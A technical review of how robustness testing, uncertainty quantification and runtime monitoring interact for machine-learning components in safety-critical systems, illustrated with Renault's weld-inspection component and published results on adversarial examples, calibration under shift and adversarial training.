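# Combining robustness, uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring for machine-learning components in critical systems

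## The three kinds of evidence and the component they describe

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, train brakes and radiation therapy machines. The established way to build such systems is to list the hazards, estimate how often each could cause harm and how severe that harm would be, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is low enough for society to tolerate. Some components of these systems, especially those that interpret camera images, now use machine learning (ML), in which software learns its behaviour from example data instead of following written rules. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study of practice up to the end of 2024, found that ML components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give little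 weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

Relying on a machine-learning component requires three kinds of evidence. Robustness evidence shows how well the component keeps working when its inputs are disturbed. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. Runtime monitoring checks the component during operation and flags cases where it should not be trusted.

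### The component

The thing to assess is the whole ML component, which is a trained model together with the pre-processing, post-processing and checks that engineers deploy with it as one unit. A mediocre network whose outputs are strictly checked can be safer than a good one whose outputs are used unchecked, so assessing the network alone is of limited use to a safety engineer. Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025), in *Introducing RUM*, also treat the component as indivisible, from specification to updates in service.

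At the carmaker Renault, for example, cameras on the production line photograph the welding seams of vehicle bodies, and a human operator inspects them, partly for legal reasons connected with user safety. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes a component that would take over some of this work. The component labels each photograph OK (a normal weld), KO (a defective weld) or UNKNOWN (undetermined), and the operator reviews only those labelled KO or UNKNOWN. All of the time saved comes from the welds the operator skips, and so does the danger, because nobody looks again at a defective weld labelled OK. A missed defect is therefore much more serious than a false alarm, which only wastes a little of the operator's time.

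In 2025 the task became a public competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. Its instructions to competitors, *How to build your AI component*, specify that the component receives a photograph, the name of the seam and the image resolution, and must return a label. It may also return a probability for each of the three labels and a score that reaches 1 when the image lies outside what the component can handle. Competitors submit the whole software package, but the evaluation uses only the component's outputs.

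### No complete specification

Verification normally means checking software against its written requirements, but for most machine-learning tasks nobody can write the requirements in full. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, explains why using the word "pedestrian". A dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but "person" is then defined as "human", and further definitions never produce anything that software could check against pixels. The white paper therefore treats the training data as part of the specification and holds it to the same standards of correctness and completeness.

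As the National Academies committee points out, no one can collect an example of every possible input, so a specification made of data always has gaps. In those gaps, safety depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training inputs should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly. The labels also depend on human judgement. Experts and line operators labelled Renault's photographs, so in practice "defective" means what one of those people decided.

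### What test accuracy leaves open

Without a full specification, engineers rely on testing, which usually measures accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model gets right. The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of images right on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark. The committee compares this with a common expectation for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough because safety targets often count failures per hour of operation and benchmarks count them per image, but a thirty-million-fold difference is large even allowing for that. The committee concludes that ML methods alone cannot close the gap. The surrounding system has to close it by catching wrong classifications before they cause accidents, using other sensors, fault detection or a component that can recognise its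 own doubtful cases.

An accuracy figure doesn't show which errors something else will catch, and it weights all errors equally. In Renault's full collection of about 114,000 photographs, 98.6% show normal welds, so a component that always answers OK scores 98.6% while missing every defect. The miss rate for defects matters more, but it is hard to measure because defects are scarce. The competition's dataset has only 500 defective welds. Even if a component caught all 500 in a fair test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

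Test data can also share the flaws of the training data. The National Academies committee describes a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A test set from the same source has the same pattern, so the classifier passes. The flaw causes errors under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data in operation and the data engineers used for training and calibration. Shift can arise because the training set had few examples of some conditions or came from a simulator, or because cases that used to be rare become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a medical imaging system.

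To limit such surprises, engineers specify the conditions under which the component is meant to work, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD). Renault's ODD covers image brightness between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation of the seam by up to 10 degrees either way and displacement of the part by up to 5 millimetres. It also allows blur to vary, because the line vibrates, but gives no range. The component must output UNKNOWN for any image outside the ODD. Data can still shift within the ODD. For example, worse vibration could make blurred images common while every image still meets the stated conditions.

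Renault's experience suggests that showing a model works is not enough to make people trust it. *Confiance.ai Day*, a March 2024 account from the French public research institute CEA-List, reports that Renault had already established that automated weld checking was feasible, but its quality managers hesitated to use it, especially on critical welds.

### Robustness

Robustness is how well a component maintains its performance when disturbances within stated limits affect its inputs. Engineers measure it in two different senses.

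The average-case sense concerns natural disturbances such as blur, poor light or a slightly tilted part. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes a test of this kind on Renault's rear-axle welds. The institute's software, AIMOS, generated images of varying quality, checked how accurate each candidate model remained while the disturbance stayed within preset limits, and ranked the models by stability. A second trial, on a collision-avoidance system from Airbus, checked whether mirror-image approaches produced mirror-image manoeuvres. Of 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable.

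The worst-case sense concerns adversarial disturbances, which are changes that an attacker chooses because they make the model fail. They are sometimes too small for a person to notice. One bad case counts, however unlikely it would be by chance. Certified robustness replaces the search for such cases with a proof. For a classifier *f* and an image *x*, the certificate guarantees that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every disturbance *δ* whose size is at most *ε*. The National Academies committee reports that such proofs cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, and that researchers had not pushed accuracy much beyond 70% on RobustBench, a benchmark of resistance to attack. The committee adds in its research agenda that simple changes to an image often cannot describe a real shift such as a change in the weather.

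In neither sense should anyone confuse stability with correctness. No disturbance whatever will change the output of a component that always answers OK.

### Uncertainty quantification

Uncertainty about an output has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from limits in the data, such as sensor noise, inconsistent labels, or a cyclist hidden around a corner. More training examples do not remove it, but a better sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because it was trained on few photographs of a certain seam. More data reduces it, and engineers can estimate it by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. The distinction helps engineers decide what to improve. If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, collecting more data is worth the money. If accuracy has levelled off, engineers should look first at the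 camera or the labelling.

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. Among all the welds that a component rates 90% likely to be sound, 90% should be sound. In symbols, Pr(sound | stated probability = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p* that the component reports. Engineers adjust the probabilities using a calibration set of labelled data kept out of training. According to the National Academies committee, this set can be fairly small, but it must resemble the data met in service as closely as possible. Other methods return a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 0.99.

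A component can be well calibrated without being useful. If it gave every weld in Renault's collection the same 98.6% probability of being sound, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the defects.

### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor watches a component's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and flags those that should not be trusted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they look for. Some check the operating domain, for instance by measuring whether a weld photograph is too dark. Others look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as a well-lit photograph with an oily rag across the seam. A third group looks for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which this particular model fails whether or not they look unusual.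 For example, one published monitor for object detectors raises an alarm when an object disappears implausibly from a sequence of images.

The paper also distinguishes two forms of distribution shift that a monitor may encounter. A covariate shift changes the appearance of the input but not its content, as when fog covers a runway. A semantic shift introduces new content, such as a kind of object absent from the training data.

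Monitors also make mistakes. The National Academies committee warns that if recognising fog requires a learned model, the check on the operating domain inherits that model's errors. If a monitor misses a bad output, the hazard remains, and if it rejects good outputs, the operator has to go back to inspecting everything.

### Who produces the evidence, and when

These three bodies of work developed separately. Robustness results are produced before deployment by ML researchers who study attacks, specialists in formal proof and software testers. They describe a model's behaviour over a whole test set. Uncertainty estimation comes from statistics and machine learning. Engineers calibrate the estimates in advance, but each prediction gets a new one. Monitoring takes place while the system is in service. Its older form comes from dependability engineers, who design systems to tolerate faults and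 derive each check from a hazard analysis of the whole system. ML researchers developed the newer form, OOD detection, largely independently, as a statistical problem about data.

Assessment practice treats the three kinds of evidence separately. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, lists robustness, uncertainty estimation and the interception of inputs from outside the application domain as separate risk areas. Uptake is also uneven. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, reports that their practical use remains limited despite advances in research. The National Academies committee found that ML researchers still mostly evaluate models on accuracy alone. For safety-critical use, the committee wants every learned component to have calibrated uncertainty and its own detector for novel inputs,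 and to be tested against adversarial attack.

Delseny and colleagues describe how the three kinds of evidence could fit together. In the innermost zone, the component works as intended. Around it is a wider zone where inputs are abnormal but robustness keeps the output good. Further out, the component fails, and monitors and backup mechanisms have to keep the system safe. Beyond that, the system fails too. In operation, however, inputs are not labelled with the zone they belong to.

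### One blurred image

Suppose the production line shakes as the camera photographs a seam, and the resulting image has a blur level of 700. The competition's *Dataset Description* assigns lower levels to blurrier images and classes anything under 950 as "blur". The component receives only the image, the seam's name and the resolution, so it can account for blur only by using the pixels. It outputs OK, with a 97% probability that the weld is sound.

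Nobody can now check whether the component would have given the same answer to a sharp photograph, but the engineers have test results from before deployment. Under the competition's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, testers blur images in increasing steps until the weld is no longer visible and record how performance falls. The resulting curve shows how the component performs on average at this degree of blur, but not whether the blur hides a crack on this particular seam.

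Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the component's 97% confidence is accurate, this weld has a 3% chance of being defective. Only 1.4% of all the welds are defective, so its estimate makes this weld more than twice as risky as the average one, even though the component labelled it OK. Whether the 3% is accurate depends on how many blurred images the calibration set contained.

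The runtime monitor determines whether the label should be used at all. Renault's operating domain allows blur but sets no limit on it, so comparing the image with the stated conditions is not enough to reject it. The protocol instead uses an informal criterion, whether the weld is "sufficiently visible", which people judged by eye when they selected the real images for the monitoring test. The monitor has to reproduce that judgement in the fraction of a second before the label takes effect. If it rejects the image, the label becomes UNKNOWN and the operator looks at the weld. If it accepts the image and the OK label is wrong, the defective weld continues down the line without anyone looking at it.

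## Why the three cannot be assessed separately

If the evidence for Renault's weld component came as three separate reports, each would rest on an unstated condition, and an assessor would need one of the other reports to check it. The calibration figures hold for images like those in the calibration set, and the robustness curve holds for the disturbances that the testers applied. The monitor's detection rate holds as long as whatever misleads the network does not also mislead the monitor. Some of these dependencies have been proved mathematically, and the rest have been found in experiments.

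### Detecting a disturbed input is nearly as hard as classifying it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, under worst-case disturbances, detecting that an image has been tampered with is only slightly easier than labelling it correctly.

The proof compares a classifier, which must label every input, with a detector, which may reject an input instead, as Renault's component does when it outputs UNKNOWN. A classifier is robust at distance *ε* for an image *x* if it correctly labels every image within *ε* of *x*. A detector is robust at distance *ε* for *x* if it correctly labels *x* itself and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within *ε*. Rejecting the undisturbed image counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

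Tramèr's theorem states that anyone with a detector robust at distance *ε* can use it to build a classifier robust at distance *ε*/2 for at least the same share of images. The classifier runs the detector on the image it receives, *x̂*, and outputs the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label the detector gives that image.

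Suppose an attacker moves a clean image *x* by at most *ε*/2 to produce *x̂*. Every image in the search lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, and so within *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* of *x*. The detector is robust over that whole region, so any label it gives there is correct. The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because *x* itself lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts *x*.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one. If it receives 010, 000 was probably sent, because 010 is one flip from 000 and two from 111. A code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's theorem, the clean image corresponds to the valid message and the disturbed image to the message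 with flipped bits.

Conversely, a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be used to build a detector. The detector runs the classifier on *x̂* and rejects *x̂* if any image within *ε*/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker moved *x* by up to *ε* to produce *x̂*, the midpoint between the two images is within *ε*/2 of each. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly because it is close to *x*, so if all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* share one label, that label is correct. However, the detector also rejects clean images that lie within *ε*/2 of a change of label.

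Both constructions need a search through every image in a region, which is intractable for a neural network, so engineers cannot use either one. The theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector's failure rate under attack is at most the sum of its ordinary errors, its false alarms and its missed attacks. For one published detector, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies that it withstood attacks of size 4 on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, a classifier could then withstand attacks of size 2 on 56% of images, but the best known classifier did so on only 10%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors the same way, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. Tramèr thinks this is mainly because most of the developers had tested only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke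 several of the detectors.

This check assumes that unlimited computation during classification would not add much robustness. Tramèr gives evidence for this but does not prove it. However, results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison was provably correct on 39% of images at one disturbance size, and a separately developed certified detector reached 37% at twice that size.

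The theorem still allows detection to cover twice the distance, which is a useful gain for a monitor. It applies only to disturbances that an opponent chooses and whose size a distance measure can express. The changes caused by fog or a worn lens are not small in any such measure, and nobody has optimised them to defeat the monitor, so a check for dark images can work well beside a fragile classifier. Tramèr notes that even adhesive patches, a common form of attack, fall outside the proof. The theorem also assumes that the classifier and the detector receive only the same image. If Renault's monitor also read a vibration sensor on the production line, it would have information that no change to the image could remove.

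Making the classifier robust does not automatically make the monitor robust. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which two classes occupy the centre and outliers lie in two corners. The example suggests that training against attacks on the two classes does not make outlier detection robust. The model also has to be trained on perturbed outliers.

### Confidence can change while the label stays the same

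The certificate described earlier, *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*), protects only the label, not the probability that the component assigns to it. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made small changes to images that lowered the model's confidence where it was right and raised it where it was wrong, without changing any label. A tester who measured only accuracy under attack would therefore have found nothing wrong. Yet in the strongest attack on one image classifier, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

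The attack worked against several popular ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, which average several models. It needs smaller disturbances than an ordinary attack because it doesn't have to change any image's predicted label. The attacker must know the correct labels, which makes large-scale use harder, and ordinary blur would not affect correctly and incorrectly classified images so differently. Still, any system that sends only its least confident cases to a human depends on the confidence ranking that this attack destroys.

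Attacks meant to change a model's predicted label can also distort its confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 16 datasets. On most of them, images altered by an attack made the model less accurate but more confident, so a system that rejected low-confidence outputs would have let many of the errors through. Good calibration on clean data offers little protection. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied language models that state their confidence in words or numbers, and found that a better-calibrated method was more vulnerable than its alternatives.

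It is less clear whether training a model against attacks on its predicted labels also protects its confidence estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that models trained this way stayed robust in a case study where the attacker tried to spoil their calibration. But *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that a model that had looked robust under standard attacks did poorly once the disturbances targeted its uncertainty. An assessor can't infer one kind of resistance from the other, and has to test both.

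### High confidence far from the training data

A neural network can be overconfident even when nobody is attacking it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, make predictions with almost full confidence on inputs unlike anything in their training set.

A ReLU network consists of units that compute max(0, *t*), which divide the input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the raw score for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For an input *x*, the points *αx* move away from the origin in a straight line as *α* grows. Because there are finitely many regions, this line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the score for class *k* is *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed, so the class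 with the largest slope gains a lead over every other class that grows linearly with *α*. With two classes, the network gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), which approaches 1, and the leading class's probability also approaches 1 when there are more classes. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes, a condition that, in the paper's view, ordinary training hardly ever violates.

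Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct overconfidence, does not solve this. It divides all the raw scores by one number, *T*, which engineers choose using the calibration set. With two classes, a raw-score lead of 5 gives 99.3% confidence, and *T* = 2 lowers that to 92.4%. But at about twice the distance, the lead doubles and confidence returns to 99.3%. A rule that rejects outputs below some confidence fails for the same reason.

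The proof applies to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not strictly cover photographs, whose pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues point out that the same technique can in principle still produce high-confidence predictions for photographs. The problem comes from the network's design rather than from classification itself. In an older design, the radial basis function network, confidence spreads almost evenly over the classes as the input moves away from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a network prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the real classes far from the data. The extra class does not make the probabilities accurate for moderately unusual inputs, such as a blurred image of a weld.

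### Calibration under shift

Most components typically receive moderately unusual inputs in service. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) presented the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift, and became the standard reference for the finding that temperature scaling often fails even when the shift is moderate.

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

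ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

An ECE of 0.03 means that stated confidence is off by 3 percentage points on average.

Recent models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs, training a small classifier on top of each. An encoder is a network, usually pretrained, that turns an image into a list of features. On clean images the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. They then added artificial clouds at five levels of severity. At the third level, 15 of the 16 encoders had an ECE above 0.2, and average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%. Almost all the errors in confidence were overconfidence. Motion blur did much less harm, with 13 of the 16 encoders staying below 0.2 at the same level.

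The results on clean images did not show which encoder to choose for cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again under cloud. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.07 at the third level of cloud. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not restore calibration. A more elaborate method, a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The clouds were synthetic, and at the highest level they covered the whole image. No method could have recovered the right answer from such an image, so the runtime monitor should reject it.

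*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an apparent exception. Three recent classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On a newly collected set of similar images, the ECE of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. This happens because a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both old and recent models, which partly offsets the recent models' initial underconfidence.

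Correcting this underconfidence can therefore make calibration worse on corrupted images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, which would look like a success in a calibration report. But under strong corruption, the same correction made calibration worse for EVA, another recent model, raising its error by 0.034 at the highest corruption level. Engineers who had tuned the correction on clean data would have unknowingly removed underconfidence that served as a safety margin under corruption.

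The exception also seems to depend on the kind of image. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error again rose with classification error in every model, including the recent ones. They attribute the better behaviour on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Weld photographs are more like the medical images, since both come from standardised equipment and the differences that matter are subtle. Renault's component will therefore probably follow the older pattern and become overconfident under a shift.

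### Robustness claims need something to check their limits

A robustness result always has the form "if the disturbance is of this kind and no larger than this, performance stays above that level". Before deployment, testers ensure that the condition holds by creating the disturbance themselves. In operation, the component has no clean original to compare its input with, so it cannot measure the disturbance size *δ*, and another way to check the condition is needed.

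The total rate of undetected errors is the rate of wrong outputs accepted inside the tested limits plus the rate accepted outside them. Robustness tests give evidence only about the first rate, so they cannot establish the total on their own. Only the monitor can reduce the second rate, by rejecting inputs outside the limits, though this matters little if such inputs are very rare.

Most of the evidence suggests that robustness to a tested disturbance does not carry over to others, so exceeding the limits may do considerable harm. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained to resist one kind of attack did about as badly as ordinary models on attacks they had not been trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025; not the satellite study of the same title) compared 326 image classifiers and found no significant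 correlation between resistance to attack and resistance to common corruptions such as compression and low contrast.

In that study, certain modern training recipes meant to improve accuracy greatly increased resistance to attack. Under the longest recipe, the share of clean accuracy that models kept when attacked rose from 0.12 to 0.47, but the share they kept under common corruptions fell from 0.50 to 0.06. An assessor who saw only the attack results would have approved a model that barely worked on poor-quality images. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar gap between two natural disturbances. At severity level 3, average accuracy was 66% under motion blur and 15% under sensor noise, so a monitor that relied on the good blur result would also have to recognise noise.

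Certified robustness methods can do part of the runtime monitoring. As Tramèr explains, a certified classifier can try to prove, for each image it receives, that every image within a chosen distance would get the same label, and reject the image if the proof fails. But a successful proof shows only that the classifier would have given the undisturbed image the same label if the disturbance was within that distance. It does not show that the disturbance was that small, or that the label is correct.

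The National Academies committee's warning about learned checks applies here too. To measure how far a seam has rotated, a program must first find the seam, and it may fail to on blurred images. The check on the limits then needs its own robustness evidence.

### Training for one property changes the others

Even if engineers could test the three properties independently, they could not improve them independently. The best-studied example is adversarial training, the main practical method for making a network resist attack. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the disturbance that hurts the model most, and the model then learns from the disturbed version. Bouniot (2026), in *Robust Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

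min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*η*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *η*), *y*) ]

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *η* for the disturbance and *L* for the penalty for a wrong answer.

Studies disagree about how adversarial training affects calibration. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained versions of the same networks. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, they reported an average calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 can't be an ordinary average gap between confidence and accuracy, because networks that are usually both right and confident could not have a gap that large. Their formula includes an exponent that can give large gaps extra weight, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. Hesse and colleagues found a slight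 increase in calibration error across 11 pairs of models. Adversarial training raised the share of accuracy that survived attack from 0.12 to 0.52, lowered accuracy on clean images from 82% to 74% and raised calibration error from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though the statistical support for the last change was weak.

The strength of the adversarial training may explain part of the disagreement. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examined 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in their training. Several had undergone adversarial training with disturbances of increasing size. The study measured how well detectors could separate ordinary images from out-of-distribution ones, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random ordinary image as more normal than a random out-of-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%.

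| Size of disturbance in training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | OOD detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 74.5% |

Mild adversarial training improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy and detection, while strong training made all three worse. A team that increased the disturbance size to obtain a better robustness certificate could therefore make its uncertainty estimates and its monitor less reliable, even if it left the code for both unchanged.

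Earlier work also found that adversarial training can worsen out-of-distribution detection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) found little effect from weak adversarial training, but at a disturbance size of 1, the error measure for a detector based on the model's own confidence was 15.32% worse. *RobustBench* (2020) reports worse detection in models trained against disturbances with a limit on the change to each pixel, but roughly normal detection when the limit is on the total change. Adversarial training also makes prediction sets larger, even on clean data, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

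Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation for one such conflict. Networks pretrained on satellite images produced internal features that changed less under corruption than those of networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Despite this apparent robustness, the satellite-pretrained networks lost just as much useful information, and their confidence barely changed. Highly confident but wrong predictions on images whose features had changed a lot made up about 14% of the total for these networks, compared with 6% for the other group. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they measured correlations. If it is right, a monitor that relies on internal features would also have less information for detecting problems.

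Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities they measured improve together across models rather than trading off. Pretraining without labels followed by full fine-tuning, for example, improved both accuracy and resistance to attack. Calibration, however, had no significant correlation with most of the other qualities. Engineers can therefore look for training methods that improve several properties, but they have to measure calibration each time.

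### The case for keeping them separate

Safety engineers have good reasons to prefer separate channels. If the network, the uncertainty estimate and the monitor use different information, one fault is less likely to disable all of them. Separate parts are also easier to audit. For example, an inspector can verify a brightness check from its formula and threshold without understanding the neural network. When a part fails its test, the engineers also know what to repair.

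The results of Krumpl and colleagues partly test the first argument. They compared detectors that use different information from the same network. The simplest uses the highest probability the network assigns to any label. It was good at identifying the network's own mistakes, with an AUROC of 85%. It scored 91% at separating ordinary from unusual images when the network had labelled the ordinary images correctly, but 68% when it had not. Another detector, GRAM, uses statistical patterns of activity across many layers. It scored 90% in both cases and was fairly steady across the different training methods, but it scored 50% at identifying the network's mistakes, which is no better than chance.

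GRAM's output did not depend on whether the network was right. Safety engineers want this independence in a second channel, but it also meant that GRAM could not warn of errors on ordinary images. A component that used GRAM alone would pass every defective weld that looked normal and that the network had misclassified. One that used stated confidence alone would be exposed to every distortion of confidence described above. The two methods complement each other, but only testing both on the same images can show how well.

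GRAM is also less independent than its steady scores suggest, because it reads the activations of the network it checks. A monitor with its own software still depends on the same camera, so dirt on the lens can affect both the monitor and the network. Full separation would require a different sensor, which many systems lack.

The audit argument holds for the parts but not for their combination. Tramèr's calculation shows that adding a detector's rates of ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks gives an upper limit on its failure rate, provided that the testers measured all of them under the same conditions. The limit may be too high because an image on which the detector fails in two ways counts twice, and Tramèr urges developers to report the combined rate directly. Multiplying failure rates, which would give a much lower figure, is valid only if the failures are independent.

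Much of the disagreement comes from treating assessment and implementation as the same question. Engineers can build the channels from separate code, data and sensors, and separate teams can maintain them. Assessors still have to run the channels together on the same inputs, including disturbed ones, and record for each input whether the label was right, the component's confidence and whether the monitor raised an alarm. The most important measure is how often a wrong label came with high confidence and no alarm, and three separate reports do not contain it.

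Training a single network to classify, estimate its uncertainty and detect unusual inputs is riskier than using separate channels. The network may do better on each task, and *RobustBench* mentions a method that improved detection by optimising it together with robustness. But one flaw in the shared features can make the network give a wrong label with high confidence while the monitor raises no alarm, so this design needs joint testing even more.

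Joint assessment also affects which assessments engineers must repeat after a change. Krumpl and colleagues found that the particular pairing of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in detection scores, far more than either did alone. A detector that worked well with one network may therefore work poorly with its successor, even if the successor is more accurate. If Renault retrains its network to cope better with blur, the old calibration report and monitor tests apply only to the previous network, so engineers must repeat both.

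## Choosing an overall scheme: RUM and its alternatives

A team that must repeat its calibration and monitor tests after every retraining needs a fixed order of work, with each test's result used to set up the next. *Safe AI* (2022), which proposes a safety engineering method based on managing uncertainty, identifies integrating these separate methods as the overarching challenge. Its long-term goal is a stock of pre-certified components that engineers could combine with monitors and backup channels, building the system's safety argument from the arguments for its parts.

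Published schemes are still well short of that goal. Some documents, such as the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* with its separate risk areas, only list the properties a component should have. *Robustness in Trustworthy Medical AI* (Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra) arranges properties such as uncertainty quantification and drift monitoring in layers. A team can use a list to check that it has forgotten nothing, but not to decide which blurred welds a monitor should reject. For that, it needs a scheme that uses the results of one step in the next. The robustness test finds the blur level at which the component starts missing too many defects, and that level becomes the monitor's target.

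### RUM and the indivisible component

RUM stands for Robustness, Uncertainty, Monitoring. Gonzalez and colleagues at the French research institute IRT SystemX and at SafenAI introduced it in November 2025. Their announcement paper presents a series of research articles and outlines three contributions.

One is a formal argument that a trustworthy AI component is indivisible. The paper defines a component as a software unit that contains both "pure and statistical functions", presumably meaning ordinary code and functions learned from data. Renault's weld component would contain both, with a formula that measures brightness, a network that labels the weld, and a rule that turns a doubtful label into UNKNOWN. If engineers change the threshold in that rule, the number of missed defects changes even though the network stays the same, so a miss rate describes the network and the rule together.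 RUM covers the specification, development, operation and updating of the whole component.

Another contribution is a set of trust metrics for those four phases. Many are non-aggregative, meaning that assessors don't merge them into one score. Experts disagree on whether to merge metrics, and the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* for Renault's welds combines six attributes into a weighted total. The last contribution is an operational framework built on "AI Blueprints", which support runtime monitoring, human-in-the-loop use, and maintenance as the component changes.

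The abstract gives no metric formulas, blueprint format or trial results. There is also little outside comment on RUM. Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues, in *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall Symposium Series*, expect it to be particularly useful in "challenged contexts", the theme of the symposium that hosted it. However, Braunschweig was scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, the French research programme from which RUM grew, so this is not an independent endorsement. From the announcement alone, a team can adopt RUM's unit of assessment and keep its metrics separate, but it has to find the working steps elsewhere.

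### The Confiance.ai method and its tools

Confiance.ai began in 2021 with French government funding. It ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. Its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault and Thales. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes the main product, an engineering method with a catalogue of largely open-source tools. A team starts with an industrial function it wants to automate and follows the method from design to operation, using the tools to measure trust attributes. The tools are grouped into nine sets, including one for robustness and one for uncertainty quantification but none for runtime monitoring.

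Awadid and Robert describe the robustness part in a paper in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (Görge, Haedecke and colleagues, 2025). This part consists of process models, shown as diagrams in the systems-engineering tool Capella, and software that supports the activities in them. The process covers empirical robustness, which testers measure by disturbing inputs, and takes place before engineers integrate the machine-learning model into a safety-critical system.

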